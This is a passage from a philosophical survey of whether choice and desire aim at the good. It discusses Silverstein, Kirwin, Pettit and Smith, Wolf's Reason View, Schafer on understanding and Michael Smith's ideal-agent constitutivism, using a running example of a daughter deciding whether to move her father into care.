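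Silverstein considers several objections to this description. Plato might say that the restaurant will look better as lunchtime approaches, so that Silverstein will have to reconsider what he ought to do. Silverstein replies that one option is clearly better, and that he expects to know what he ought to do the whole time he is deciding. Davidson would say that Silverstein has judged only that he ought to eat at home given what he knows, and has yet to judge outright that he ought to. Silverstein insists that he has made the outright judgment and still has no intention either way. Nishi Shah accepts a gap between judgment and intention, but thinks that it involves no further reasoning. Silverstein objects that we could not then criticize someone as irrational for intending to eat out against his own judgment.

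The example is convincing, but it does not show that he can choose a place to eat while seeing nothing good in his choice. If he ends up in the restaurant, it will presumably be because he likes the food there. To support the stronger conclusion, he compares choice with belief. People weigh evidence and reach conclusions without thinking of the evidence as "reasons" or of the conclusion as what they ought to believe. He thinks he can likewise weigh the cost of a restaurant against its attractions, and decide, without thinking of either choice as justified.

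Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, sets out the argument that he has to resist:

1. To act for a reason, a person must respond to it as a reason. Someone with a terror of fire who bolts at the sound of an alarm has a reason to leave, but she is not responding to the way it justifies leaving.
2. A person can respond to something as a reason only by representing it as a reason.
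3. So people act for reasons only when they take those reasons to justify what they are doing.

Setiya would reject the first premise. Silverstein objects that this separates the capacity to act for reasons from the capacity that makes it appropriate to criticize people for acting on bad ones, and so cannot explain why the two always seem to go together. He would rather reject the second premise, as Velleman does. Perhaps a person can respond to what justifies an action while thinking of it only as what makes the action intelligible, just as Lois Lane can have thoughts about Superman while thinking of him only as Clark Kent. But Clark Kent is Superman, and Silverstein accepts that his solution works only if the justifying force of a reason is likewise identical to something we can describe without normative terms. Many value realists deny any such identity, so if they keep the first premise,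 they have to accept the conclusion.

### From what choice does to what it ought to do

A defender can concede the counterexamples and claim only that choice ought to track the good. The most modest version of this claim, which Silverstein attributes to Derek Parfit and Scanlon, among others, is that rationality requires people to do what they judge they ought to do. On this view, Ana is irrational if she concludes that her father should stay at home and then signs the care-home forms anyway. That may well be true, but it is a claim about a normative aim and does not imply that Ana, or anyone else, is trying to meet the standard.

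Kirwin defends the more ambitious view that in exemplary intentional actions the agent sees some good in what he does, and that actions lacking this are defective as intentional actions. She no longer treats seeing some good in an action as a condition for performing it intentionally. Suppose someone asks the man outside the burning house, "If the fire strikes you as no reason to run, why are you running?" He can only repeat his first answer, almost as if he were reporting on somebody else. He could turn back at any moment, but he doesn't experience the running as wholly his own doing. Kirwin holds that how an agent understands his action partly determines whether it is intentional, so the man's bafflement makes his running less of an intentional action. She says much the same about people who act against their better judgment.

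One might reply that the smoker's action, though foolish or half-hearted, is still a perfectly good example of intentional action. Kirwin answers that the smoker lacks a full sense of being the one who is doing it, and that this sense is central to agency. This describes the smoker rather well but does not obviously fit cheerful malice. Velleman imagines a Satan who rejects the good wholeheartedly and is not baffled by himself. Even if this Satan is defective as an agent, it doesn't follow that he is pursuing the good and failing.

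### Kirwin on deciding what to do

Kirwin (2019), in *Value Realism and the First-Person Perspective*, starts instead from the fairly rare occasions when people consciously try to decide what to do. They may list pros and cons, sleep on it, or imagine tasting each dish on a menu. Some toss a coin and notice whether their heart sinks. Kirwin counts this as a way of deciding, but she thinks someone who simply follows the result of the toss has given up on deciding. A person who is still trying to decide cannot think that any answer they might reach would be as good as any other. They are trying to get something right, even if several answers would be acceptable or the question isn't a moral one.

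The philosopher Thomas Nagel had made this observation, and David Enoch had used it to argue for realism about value. Kirwin thinks it needs more support before it can lead to that conclusion. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who is trying to decide what to do takes some answers to be better than others, and not merely because she will end up choosing them.
2. What makes them better must be either her own attitudes or something of value outside them.
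3. From her point of view, an attitude can make an answer better only if, in having it, she is finding something in the world to be worth wanting or doing.
4. So in trying to decide, she is already looking for value outside her own attitudes.

An anti-realist, who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes, can accept the first step and say that attitudes are enough to set the standard. Kirwin borrows Sharon Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else. Ann has reason to buy a calculator, and she could get this wrong by buying an abacus she can't use, even though the standard comes entirely from what she values. Enoch replies to anti-realists who appeal to desires that anyone who decides what to do by consulting a desire also judges that the desire makes the action sensible. Kirwin finds this reply inadequate, because anti-realists such as Street and Korsgaard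 already include such judgments among the attitudes on which value depends.

Her own answer is the third step, and she defends it by returning to Schroeder's example of Ronnie. When Ronnie decides whether to go to the party, he thinks about dancing, which is fun and lets him let off steam, rather than looking inside himself for a desire to dance. Kirwin calls such desires transparent, meaning that for Ronnie, wanting to dance just is finding it worth doing. She contrasts him with a former monk, from work by Alec Hinshelwood, who gets an urge to hurt himself whenever he has an erotic thought, though he no longer accepts the ideas that once made sense of the urge. He knows that he could satisfy it by leaving his friends and going home, but if anything it gives him a reason to stay, since they would stop him. He might go home just to relieve the tension, but then he would be acting on his wish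 to avoid discomfort, which he does find worth avoiding. Kirwin concludes that a desire that strikes its owner as a mere fact about himself cannot settle what to do in the way that Ronnie's does.

Schroeder can reply that Ronnie doesn't need to think about his desire. On Schroeder's theory, Ronnie's reason is that there will be dancing, and his desire is a background condition that makes this fact a reason for him. Kirwin answers that Ronnie ought to be able to think through the whole explanation without his reason ceasing to make sense to him. If Ronnie tells himself that nothing about dancing recommends it except that he happens to want it, he regards his desire much as the monk regards his own.

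Her account of what people attend to when they deliberate is persuasive, and it counts against any Humean who thinks people mainly consult their own desires. It is less clear that they attend to value. Ronnie may be thinking about the music and the exhilaration without thinking that dancing is worthwhile apart from anyone's attitudes, just as Silverstein can think about the price of lunch without thinking of it as a reason. A Humean can also say that the monk's urge to hurt himself doesn't decide the matter because he has a much more settled wish not to be hurt.

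Kirwin acknowledges the objection that she has shown only how things seem to someone deliberating, and says she cannot fully answer it. J. L. Mackie, for instance, could agree that people look for independent value when they deliberate but deny that any exists. The objection is serious for value realism but much less so for the standing aim, since people can search for something that does not exist, as explorers searched for El Dorado.

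She also denies that her argument is a form of constitutivism. She does not claim that deciding what to do is what makes someone an agent, and she writes about it only because it is a useful place to notice how people relate to value. She thinks value is real whatever agents believe, not because they cannot help believing in it. Her argument therefore does not depend on any claim about what agency requires, and she does not try to show that every agent must aim at value.

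### Ana's decision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes a view of all reasoning as aimed at settling questions. Ana could settle whether to move her father by tossing a coin. If a friend suggested this, she might be tempted after a bad night, but she would probably refuse, because the coin could give the wrong answer. So she wants more than to have the question settled. She need not think that every part of the decision has a single correct answer, though. If she decides to move him and two care homes seem equally good, she might happily toss a coin to choose between them.

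It is harder to say what would make an answer wrong. When she considers her father's wish to stay, she thinks about his garden and how lost he was in hospital, not about how much she happens to mind his being unhappy. Kirwin would say that she is trying to see how much his wish matters. But we would also expect these thoughts from a daughter who cares about her father's welfare for its own sake, and Humeans allow for such concern. Her deliberation supports the milder version of the value claim, on which she is trying to work out what her own ends call for. To support the realist version, it would have to show that she could still be wrong even if those ends were coherent and informed.

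Suppose Ana concludes on Sunday that she ought to move him, but by Monday she still has not signed the forms. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do, if this is knowledge of a fact, does not settle what to do. Ana may now have the answer she was looking for and need only to act on it. If she finally signs because she cannot bear to look at the forms any longer, she was still trying to get the answer right on Sunday, but that aim is not why she signs.

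Her brother wouldn't decide how to sell the house by flipping a coin either. He wants a good price and thinks some ways of selling are better than others, so Kirwin's observation about deliberation applies to him too. But he is trying to get the sale right. He has never tried to decide how much their father's wishes should count, and Kirwin's argument doesn't imply that he must.

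## Rational capacities directed at both fact and value

Ana's brother knows how to find out what a house is worth. If people find out what matters with the same capacity, or one that works the same way, he may already be able to weigh their father's wishes, even though he has never tried. Several philosophers have defended versions of this idea, starting from what a person can respond to instead of asking separately what beliefs and desires aim at.

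### Pettit and Smith on conversation

Suppose Ana tells her brother over the phone that their father has stopped cooking for himself. Her brother says there was fresh soup on the stove last week. Each offers evidence that they think might change the other's mind. In "Freedom in Belief and Desire" (1996), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith identify what people in such a conversation assume about each other. Ana and her brother assume that there are norms for what to believe, so one of them may be believing the wrong thing. Each also assumes that the other can recognize what the norms require and can come to believe it. There would be little point in offering evidence to someone who could not see its force, or who could see it but could not change their mind.

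If a person with these capacities makes a mistake, we can say that he ought to have believed otherwise and that he could have. Pettit and Smith conclude that he is a free and responsible believer. They call this freedom "orthonomy", from the Greek words for "right" and "law", because he is ruled by what is right rather than, as in autonomy, by himself. It is not a power to believe whatever he likes, which nobody has if Williams was right about believing at will.

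Pettit and Smith extend the argument to desire, roughly as follows.

1. People who discuss what to believe assume that there are norms for belief, and that each of them can recognize these norms and respond to them.
2. People who discuss what to do make the corresponding assumptions about norms for desire and action.
3. Anyone who can recognize and respond to such norms is free and responsible.
4. So if these assumptions are true, people are free and responsible in what they desire and do, as well as in what they believe.

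The second premise extends the argument from facts to values. It is plausible as a description of how people talk. Ana might tell her brother that he is ignoring what their father wants in much the same tone as she tells him that he is wrong about the soup. In both cases she thinks he is missing something he could see if he tried.

Smith and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, look for another parallel of this kind. They discuss Frankfurt's idea that a desire is a person's own if she has the right higher-order desires about it. They object that this account does not readily extend to beliefs, which people can also identify with to varying degrees. Ana might notice that she believes all care homes are neglectful, realize that she picked this up from her mother, and feel that it isn't really her own view. People do seem able to step back from both beliefs and desires, but a Humean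 can accept this and say that Ana disowns a desire when it conflicts with the rest of what she wants.

A Humean can also accept everything Pettit and Smith say about belief but still reject their second premise. If Ana's brother agrees with her about the facts and still doesn't care what their father wants, the Humean will say that she can plead or bargain with him, and that if she keeps arguing she is trying to change his feelings. People share so many ends that discussing what to do is usually worthwhile, even if no norm applies to the ends.

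Pettit and Smith could reply that Ana thinks her brother is wrong, not merely different from her. She probably does, but Mackie could accept this and say that she is assuming something false. A better reply is that even Humeans should recognize some norms for desire. If people are irrational when they don't do what they judge they ought to do, they presumably also go wrong when they have no inclination to do it, like someone who accepts that the evidence is conclusive and still can't believe the conclusion. This reply leaves open whether the judgments themselves can be wrong when they are coherent and informed, a question Smith later tries to answer with an argument about an ideal agent.

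Pettit and Smith's argument is about what people are answerable for and capable of, which may differ from what they are trying to do. Someone who sincerely joins a conversation about what to believe is presumably trying to get the answer right. But the brother can hang up at any time, and he might be arguing about the soup only to wear Ana down.

### Wolf on the True and the Good

Susan Wolf asks what a person must be like to deserve praise or blame. She gave an early version of her answer in *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980) and developed it in her book *Freedom Within Reason* (1990).

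Wolf rejects the view that people are responsible whenever they act on their own values. Her counterexample is JoJo, whose father was a brutal dictator and raised him to have the same values. As Russell (2024) describes the case in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, JoJo grows up to be just as cruel, and because of his upbringing he can neither tell right from wrong nor revise what he values. He acts on values that he endorses, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible for what he does. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that a responsible person must be the ultimate source of her own character and able to choose against any reason. Wolf thinks this view is incoherent, and that nobody would have a reason to want such a power, since it would only allow people to act irrationally.

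On Wolf's own theory, the Reason View, responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons or, in another of her phrases, to act in accordance with the True and the Good. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, explain that she divides this into an ability to know what is true and good and an ability to turn that knowledge into action. JoJo lacks the first ability. A kleptomaniac may know that she shouldn't steal but be unable to act on that knowledge.

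On Wolf's Reason View, someone who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done otherwise, but someone who does right can deserve praise even if she could not. Wolf admits that this asymmetry is curious. Suppose a woman sees a child drowning and jumps in to save him without stopping to think. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stood by. Wolf thinks she still deserves praise, because she had the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons and used it. Wolf's example of blame is Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose is to blame because she can see what she ought to do and nothing prevents her from doing it. Wolf requires the same ability of both women, and Rose needs an alternative only because she is doing the wrong thing.

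Philosophers have attacked both halves of this asymmetry. Russell quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on the Roman hero Cato, whom an ancient author described as good because he could not be otherwise. Reid thought that if this were literally true, the praise would belong to Cato's constitution and not to Cato. Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf about praise but object to her claim about blame. In their example, Joe plans to push a child off a pier. Max wants him to succeed and has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him go through with it if he began to waver. Joe never wavers, so the device does nothing. It seems clear that Joe is to blame, although he couldn't have done otherwise.

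A defender of Wolf could limit the asymmetry to cases in which whatever makes the action inevitable also helps to bring it about, as JoJo's upbringing does. Fischer and Ravizza consider this version and find it much weaker than the original. But their example barely weakens the idea that responsible people must be able to respond to what is valuable. Joe, unlike JoJo, can presumably see what is wrong with drowning a child, and Max's device has removed only his opportunity to act on that understanding. R. Jay Wallace, whose theory Russell compares with Wolf's, thinks such a general ability is enough for responsibility. We can reasonably expect a professional athlete to make an easy catch, for example, even if she drops the ball on a particular occasion.

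People may not share Wolf's reaction to JoJo, either. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) presents data on what people think about him, and these do not seem to support her claim that we intuitively excuse him. But someone could blame JoJo while accepting that he can't see what is wrong with cruelty, and that inability is what matters for the value claim.

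An ability to get things right does not imply an aim of getting them right. Someone who can speak French may never try to, and Rose is able to respond to her reasons for grading the papers but isn't trying to this evening. A person can also have the aim without the ability. JoJo might sincerely try to live as a man should and always get it wrong, because he has only his father's example to go by. He is also a problem for anyone who ascribes the ability to every reflective agent. He can presumably step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, but he will answer by his father's standards.

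*Freedom and Reason* reads Wolf as holding that the "goal of freedom" is the single-minded pursuit of goodness and truth. That pursuit could be what freedom is good for even if free people aren't engaged in it. Madden's review of *Freedom Within Reason* quotes Wolf's advice to cultivate an open and active mind and an attitude of alertness to the world, so that one can come to appreciate the True and the Good. This advice would be less necessary if every responsible person were already trying hard to appreciate them.

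In a passage that Russell quotes, Wolf connects fact with value by defining Reason as the highest "faculty or set of faculties" there is, which in most circumstances will help us form true beliefs and good values. The phrase "set of faculties" allows for one faculty that tracks the facts and a different one that shapes our values. JoJo's case suggests that someone could track the facts well without having good values, because nothing in the story stops him from being shrewd about troop movements or the price of grain. So it would take a further argument to show that someone who can find out the facts can also find out what is valuable.

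A Humean will doubt that there is anything about value to discover through Reason. Wolf considers a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is objectively good. According to Fischer and Ravizza, Wolf regards nihilism as contrary to the spirit of the Reason View but strictly compatible with it. For the nihilist, the ability to appreciate the True and the Good is reduced to an ability to recognize the True. Praise and blame then lose their basis, and only a thin kind of responsibility remains. So a person could accept a version of Wolf's theory that supports the fact claim but not the value claim.

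Russell develops a related objection from the work of Bernard Williams. Some people are rational by any ordinary test and function well in society, but reasoning about ethics has no effect on them. On the view Russell describes, this is because they lack any disposition that ethical considerations could engage, not because they lack a rational ability. A Humean would say the same about Ana's brother.

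Wolf replies that she assumes very little about value, only that some values are better than others by a standard that isn't arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent. She also thinks that reason constrains our values without fully settling them, so two reasonable people might decide differently about Ana's father without either of them missing anything. This is a good answer to the complaint that people who disagree about ethics need not be irrational, but it won't persuade a Humean, who denies that there is any such standard.

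### Schafer on understanding

In *Constitutivism about Reasons*, Schafer argues that one general capacity deals with questions of both fact and value, an argument missing from Wolf's definition. He starts from Korsgaard's idea that reflective agents need the concept of a reason because, once they step back from an impulse, they need a reason to go along with it. Korsgaard holds that the constitutive aim of agency is to unify oneself. Schafer objects, much as Kirwin does to Humeans, that when people reflect, they usually aren't looking inward at their attitudes. Ana is trying to work out what is true and what to do, and Schafer proposes that we can discover the function of rationality by asking what it would take for her to succeed.

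Reaching the correct answers, meaning true beliefs and correct intentions, is almost exactly the standing aim. Schafer thinks that this is an incomplete account of success, even for matters of fact. Suppose a doctor tells Ana that her father isn't safe on his own. She believes it, and it is true, but she may still have no idea whether the trouble is his memory, his balance or his new tablets, so she has good reason to keep inquiring. She lacks understanding, which Schafer describes as properly structured knowledge of what is the case, how, why and so on. Understanding comes in degrees, and it requires grasping how facts explain one another. A student can know many separate facts about biology without understanding biology.

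Schafer also argues that if reflection aimed only at correct answers, people would have no use for the concept of a reason, which lets them see how one answer explains another. This supports his view that people often seek understanding, as Buckareff's historian did with the bombing. It is harder to believe that every inquiry falls short without understanding. Ana, for example, wants to know when the bus leaves and has no interest in why it leaves then. Schafer can say that knowing the time settles her question while leaving more to understand about the timetable, but it would be odd to call her inquiry less than fully successful because of that.

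The practical case is similar. Suppose Ana moves her father because a friend she trusts told her it was the right thing to do. Her friend may be right, but Ana doesn't understand why she should do it. Practical understanding includes knowing why one should do something and how to do it. Even ordinary means-end reasoning contributes to this understanding, because through it Ana knows that she is visiting the care home on a Sunday to see how many staff are there at weekends. Schafer (2022), in *Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, defines practical understanding as an understanding of what ought to be that makes its objects actual through action. Ana's theoretical understanding of her father's illness has to fit the facts, whereas her practical understanding brings about what it represents when she understands that she should break the news to him herself and does so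 for that reason.

Schafer (2019), in *Rationality as the Capacity for Understanding*, claims that the main advantages of this view are that it gives a more unified account of theoretical and practical rationality and explains why it is rational to favour better explanations. Beliefs that do nothing to explain one another would not amount to understanding, however many were true. Schafer adds that someone who understands a subject can normally explain it to others and follow their explanations of it. He thinks this helps to explain why rational people listen to testimony and are sensitive to what other people care about. He attributes the same basic picture to Immanuel Kant, and *Kant's Reason* (Schafer 2023) presents theoretical and practical reason as two manifestations of one capacity.

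Velleman also connects acting for reasons with understanding, but he means the agent's psychological understanding of herself. He avoided a view like Schafer's because he thought it would be circular. He wanted to explain what makes actions right or good by their intelligibility, so he could not also say that they are intelligible because they are right or good. Schafer has two answers. He can describe practical understanding as understanding what to do, in something like the way a command specifies what to do, without mentioning goodness. Or he can describe it using the concept "ought", if he first explains that concept by its role in thought and action, and only then works out what it refers to. He concedes that this would not be trivial, but it shows that the circle is avoidable.

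Schafer gets from fact to value by treating "whether to do it" as the same sort of question as "whether it is so", with understanding as the full answer to both. A Humean can object that the brother already understands what to do. He is phoning an estate agent to get a valuation, which he wants so that he can sell. He could explain this to Ana, and she would easily follow it. The Humean says the brother would have to get something right about the world to understand why their father keeps falling, but needs only the relevant facts and a clear view of what he wants to understand what to do.

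Schafer would answer that practical understanding demands more. People sometimes reject a desire as misleading because it conflicts with their overall understanding of what to do, even when they feel no opposing desire, much as they may distrust their eyes. A Humean can probably accommodate this by appealing to the coherence of a person's ends. But Schafer also holds that understanding involves reasons that other rational people could in principle appreciate as valid. That might count against the brother, since Ana follows his reasoning but doesn't think it justifies anything.

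This is the least developed part of the argument. Plausibly, someone who could not explain physics to a competent listener does not fully understand it. It is much less obvious that the brother understands what to do only if Ana could accept his reasons, and Schafer describes his discussion of such requirements as at most the beginning of an account.

Even if the account succeeds, a capacity can have a function that its owner doesn't care about. Schafer derives standards for good reasoning from the function of rationality, so its aim is at least normative, but this doesn't make a person take up any particular question. He also allows that people can doubt these standards, and says only that they will fail to understand if they don't comply with them. He thinks this failure matters more to people than the loss of unity or autonomy that Korsgaard warns of. It probably does to Ana, who would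 hate to move her father without knowing why it was right, but her brother might not mind as long as the house sells.

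## Michael Smith's argument from the ideal agent

Michael Smith argues that anyone who can want things and work out how to get them has a reason to care about other people's ability to do the same. Ana's brother wants to sell the house and is good at finding out what he needs to know to sell it. If Smith is right, the brother has a reason to care about their father, whether or not he wants to. Smith had already claimed, with Pettit, that there are norms for desire as well as for belief. In papers from 2011 onwards, he has tried to derive norms for desire from the nature of agency.

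Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starts from an account of action that he traces to Hume. A person acts when a final desire, a desire for something for its own sake, combines with a belief about how to get it, and together they cause her body to move in the right way. Hume thought that we can fault the belief, or the way she combines it with the desire, but never the final desire. Smith considers a man who knowingly tortures a baby for fun and cares about nothing else. On Hume's view the man may be making no mistake, and we might even have to call him irrational if he held back. Smith wants to avoid this result while keeping the account of action. If he succeeds, Humeans will have to accept that every agent has reason to care about its own grasp of the truth and about something of substantive value, namely people's ability to know the world and get what they want in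 it.

### From two capacities to two desires

Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals things without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. Smith thinks agents are like toasters and burglars in this respect. His argument runs roughly as follows.

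1. An agent is something with the capacities to know the world and to realize its final desires in it.
2. So an ideal agent has and exercises both capacities fully and robustly, which means that it would still do so if its desires or its circumstances were very different.
3. If Hume is right, an ideal agent could have any final desire at all, including a desire to believe something whatever the evidence.
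4. An agent with that desire could not fully exercise both capacities, because one would require her to believe the thing regardless and the other would require her to believe it only if it was true.
5. A dominant desire not to interfere with her own knowledge, one that overrides desires like the desire to believe, would remove the conflict. Nothing else would do so as well, so an ideal agent has this desire.
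6. The same reasoning applies to her capacity to realize her desires, and to both capacities as she will have them later. So she also wants to do what she can now to make sure that she keeps them.
7. Other people's capacities can depend on what she does now, much as her own later capacities do. So she wants to help everyone have these capacities and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
8. What an agent has reason to want for its own sake is whatever it would want if it were ideal. So every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere.

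Smith thinks much of ordinary morality follows. For example, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't feel like going. He has given her a false belief about where he will be, and she has lost the chance to spend the evening on something else she wanted. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that nobody outside the family deserves trust has failed to help her, because she depends on him to develop her capacities.

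Smith also thinks this theory shows some truth in the claims that belief aims at the truth and desire aims at the good. Ana's beliefs should match what she would know if she were ideal, and her desires should match what she would want. These aims are normative, so Smith claims only that the brother would want to help their father if he were ideal, not that he secretly wants to already. Smith adds that someone who fails to help is at fault if they were able to follow arguments like this one and didn't.

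### Whether an ideal agent needs a desire for truth

Suppose Ana wants, for its own sake, to believe that her father is happy at home. If she were perfect at getting what she wants, she would believe it even if he was miserable, but if she were perfect at knowing the world, she would believe it only if he was happy. Smith thinks the most plausible Humean reply is to score an agent separately on the two capacities and accept that ideal agents have some tension in their psychology. He would accept this only if nothing could reduce the tension, and he thinks an agent's desire to protect her own knowledge would reduce it.

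The Humean could also deny that there is a conflict. Smith's latest statement of the argument, in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), requires an ideal agent to be able to realize her desires only to the extent that they are realizable. Someone who knew all about Ana's father could not also believe that he was happy when he wasn't, so her desire to believe it would be unrealizable, like a wish to be in two places at once. Smith could answer that she might be able to take a pill that produced the belief. Then she could not fully exercise both her capacity for knowledge and her capacity to realize her desires, and unless something in her favoured knowledge, the outcome would depend on how strongly she wanted to believe.

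It is less clear that what favours knowledge in the ideal agent has to be a desire. She might just have no wish to believe anything against the evidence. Smith would say that this is too fragile, because she could easily have had such a wish. But she might instead be unable to act on one, as most of us cannot form a belief just by deciding to. This inability would have to cover her actions as well as her beliefs, since Ana can deceive herself by phoning only the cousin who always says their father is fine. An agent with this broader inability would be safe from self-deception without wanting the truth. Smith argues for a desire on the grounds that he can think of no other psychological state that would protect her equally well, but this inability seems to be one.

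He could reply that it is itself a desire. On his reading of Hume, a final desire may be just a disposition to bring something about, so a settled disposition to keep one's own mind working properly would count. That makes the step easier to accept, but it also means that a person could have the desire without caring about the truth in the way Ana does when she hates the thought of being wrong about her father.

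The desire is also more about being able to know things than about knowing any particular thing. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, discusses a case of Smith's in which a patient has an incurable disease that is destroying her ability to think. A drug would make her believe, falsely, that she is getting better, and this belief would slow the disease. As Davis interprets Smith, an ideal agent would take the drug if doing so would leave her knowing more, and realizing more of her final desires, over her whole life. So an ideal agent could have good reason to believe something false, but only to protect the capacities she needs to know other things and realize her desires.

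### From coherence to robustness

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits *The Moral Problem*, his book from thirty years earlier. He still holds that moral requirements give people reasons whatever they want, and that what is desirable depends on what people would desire if they were beyond reasoned criticism. In the book, he also claimed that everyone who met this condition would share the same final desires, because moral argument would gradually lead them to agree. He now thinks his case for this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully study each other's premises and reject them. One becomes a utilitarian, who thinks we should do whatever best promotes overall well-being, and the other does not. To show that one of them started from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable.

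So Smith begins with agency instead, and compares the Humean conception of an ideal agent with his own. He prefers whichever assumes less and makes ideal agents more robust, and he thinks the two assume about the same. To be fair to the Humean, he adds self-control to the Humean's ideal agent. This might be as simple as the agent's habit of pinching himself whenever he is about to act against his better judgment, if the pain brings him back into line. But what this agent wants today may still lead him to sabotage what he will want next year. The Humean can stipulate that the agent's desires happen to fit together over time, but if they had been slightly different, the agent would have had no reason to hold back. On Smith's conception, lacking the desire not to interfere is itself a fault. An agent who found that he lacked it would still have a reason not to sabotage his future, and could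 use his self-control to act on that reason.

This improves on the earlier argument in one way, because it no longer depends on someone wanting to believe something regardless of the evidence. The desires to help and not to interfere need only be "suitably strong", so an ideal agent weighs them against her other desires. Beyond that, people have reason to do whatever they like, and two ideal agents could live very differently. So Smith has given up the idea that ideal agents would agree about everything worth wanting, and he postpones arguing that his conception is the best one available.

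The new argument depends heavily on robustness. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith says that the Humean view entails a contradiction, because an ideal agent could have any final desires and yet would need certain ones in order to be robust. A Humean can avoid the contradiction by requiring less robustness. Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, had already questioned the assumption that an ideal agent must have what it takes to stay ideal. He gives the example of a missile, which does its job by destroying itself.

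Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies on Smith's behalf that even a missile's guidance system must last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. Telling a joke ends with the punch line, but spending time with friends has no such end point. She thinks our final desires are mostly like this, since a person who wants to be a good neighbour doesn't hope to finish being one. That is true of most people, but a Humean ideal agent can have any final desires. One who wanted only to see the northern lights once would be finished after seeing them. Lindeman could say that an agent should be ready for desires it doesn't yet have. This is sensible advice for anyone who expects to want other things, but it is not obvious that someone who ignores it is a worse agent.

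### From a later self to strangers

Smith's original reason for including other people is that Ana directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can influence what she will believe next year, for instance by keeping a diary of her father's falls, but she can influence what her brother will believe in much the same way. Smith concludes that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to protect her own later capacities and nobody else's. Bukoski objects that Ana's relationship to her later self also differs from her relationship to her brother, most obviously because the person who reads the diary next year will be Ana. Smith would need to explain why this difference is irrelevant without assuming that she ought to be impartial, which is part of what he is trying to prove.

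Lindeman thinks Smith doesn't need the claim that the two relationships are alike in every relevant way. She appeals instead to the fact that agents depend on one another. Ana relies on the neighbour and the doctor to tell her how her father is, and if she undermined their ability to find things out, she would undermine her own. Nobody knows whom they will come to depend on, and in principle it could be anyone. So an agent who wants everyone to have working capacities has the best chance of keeping her own.

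This gives Ana a reason to look after people who might be useful to her, but the reason seems instrumental, and Smith needs her to want to help them for its own sake. Lindeman answers that a purely self-interested agent would sometimes fail to foresee whom she would need. But such an agent would also fail to foresee who would get in her way, and Lindeman acknowledges that helping people may make them better able to hinder us. Ana is unlikely ever to need a stranger on another continent or to be hindered by one, and it is hard to see why an ideal agent would take account of only the first possibility.

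Smith's more recent argument starts from Ana's vulnerability to other people. If her neighbours leave her alone only because they happen to feel like it, her capacities are fragile. They are secure only if the people around her want to help her and not to interfere, and Smith now says that ideal agents can exist only in the company of other ideal agents. This explains why Ana needs other people to have these desires, but not why she needs to have them towards other people. Leaving a stranger alone makes the stranger's capacities more secure, not her own, and hers would be just as secure if she were selfish and the people around her were reliably kind.

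Smith can say that the standard for being an ideal agent is the same for everyone, so if Ana's neighbours need these desires to be ideal, she does too. But her neighbours' desires make Ana secure, and the Humean will deny that they make the neighbours themselves any better as agents. Perhaps an ideal must be one that all agents could reach together. It is natural to require this of a moral ideal, but some kinds set standards that their members can't all meet together. In one of Smith's own examples, a good tennis player reliably wins all of his games, and two players can't both do that against each other. So something about agents in particular would have to make their standard a cooperative one.

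### Whether the ideal has any authority

Even if ideal agents want to help, people may have no reason to be like them. The standard for being a good burglar, for example, gives nobody a reason to steal well. David Enoch, whose "schmagent" asks why he should be an agent, presses this point against Smith's theory in *Constitutivism: On Rabbits, Hats, and Holy Grails*. Lindeman quotes him asking why we should care about the function of agency. She replies that Smith needs only to explain why certain reasons apply to everyone, not to make anyone care.

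Smith's explanation is the eighth step, which links reasons to what an ideal agent would want. In *The Ethics of Agency* he says that reasons get whatever authority they have from the ideality of ideal agents. Bukoski thinks this hides a shift between two senses of "ideal". An ideal agent can be an excellent example of an agent, as a toaster can be an excellent toaster, or she can be fully rational, so that her desires show us what we have reason to do. Smith's older work linked our reasons to fully rational agents, whereas his recent argument concerns what agents need to be excellent examples of their kind.

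Lindeman tries to close this gap. Smith required fully rational agents to have all the relevant true beliefs, because an ignorant agent would want the right things only by luck. Lindeman argues that the same is true of an agent who lacks the desire to protect her own knowledge, since such an agent might deceive herself about what is desirable and would avoid doing so only by luck. Lindeman concludes that a fully rational agent must also have whatever desires keep her capacities working properly.

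Lindeman's reply is convincing about the desire for truth. If Ana wanted advice about her father, she would do better to ask someone who isn't inclined to fool herself. The reply is much less convincing about the desire to help strangers, since someone with no wish to help anyone in another country could still give Ana excellent advice. To extend the reply to that desire, we would have to accept Lindeman's claim about how far agents depend on one another.

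One might also suspect that Smith's description of agency is not neutral. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism, the older view on which living things have natures that settle what it is for them to do well. Most people would agree with Smith's first step, that agents know things and act on their desires. He assumes more when he says that an ideal agent must have these capacities to a maximal degree and keep them whatever happens. That ideal will attract someone who already thinks it important for people to be able to know the world and live as they choose, but a Humean can fairly ask why it should matter to those who don't.

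### When helping means interfering

Ana's father is losing both capacities that Smith thinks matter. He forgets what happened yesterday, and he can no longer manage some of the things he wants to do. A care home might slow this down, so the desire to help counts in favour of moving him. But he wants to stay at home, and moving him would be interfering.

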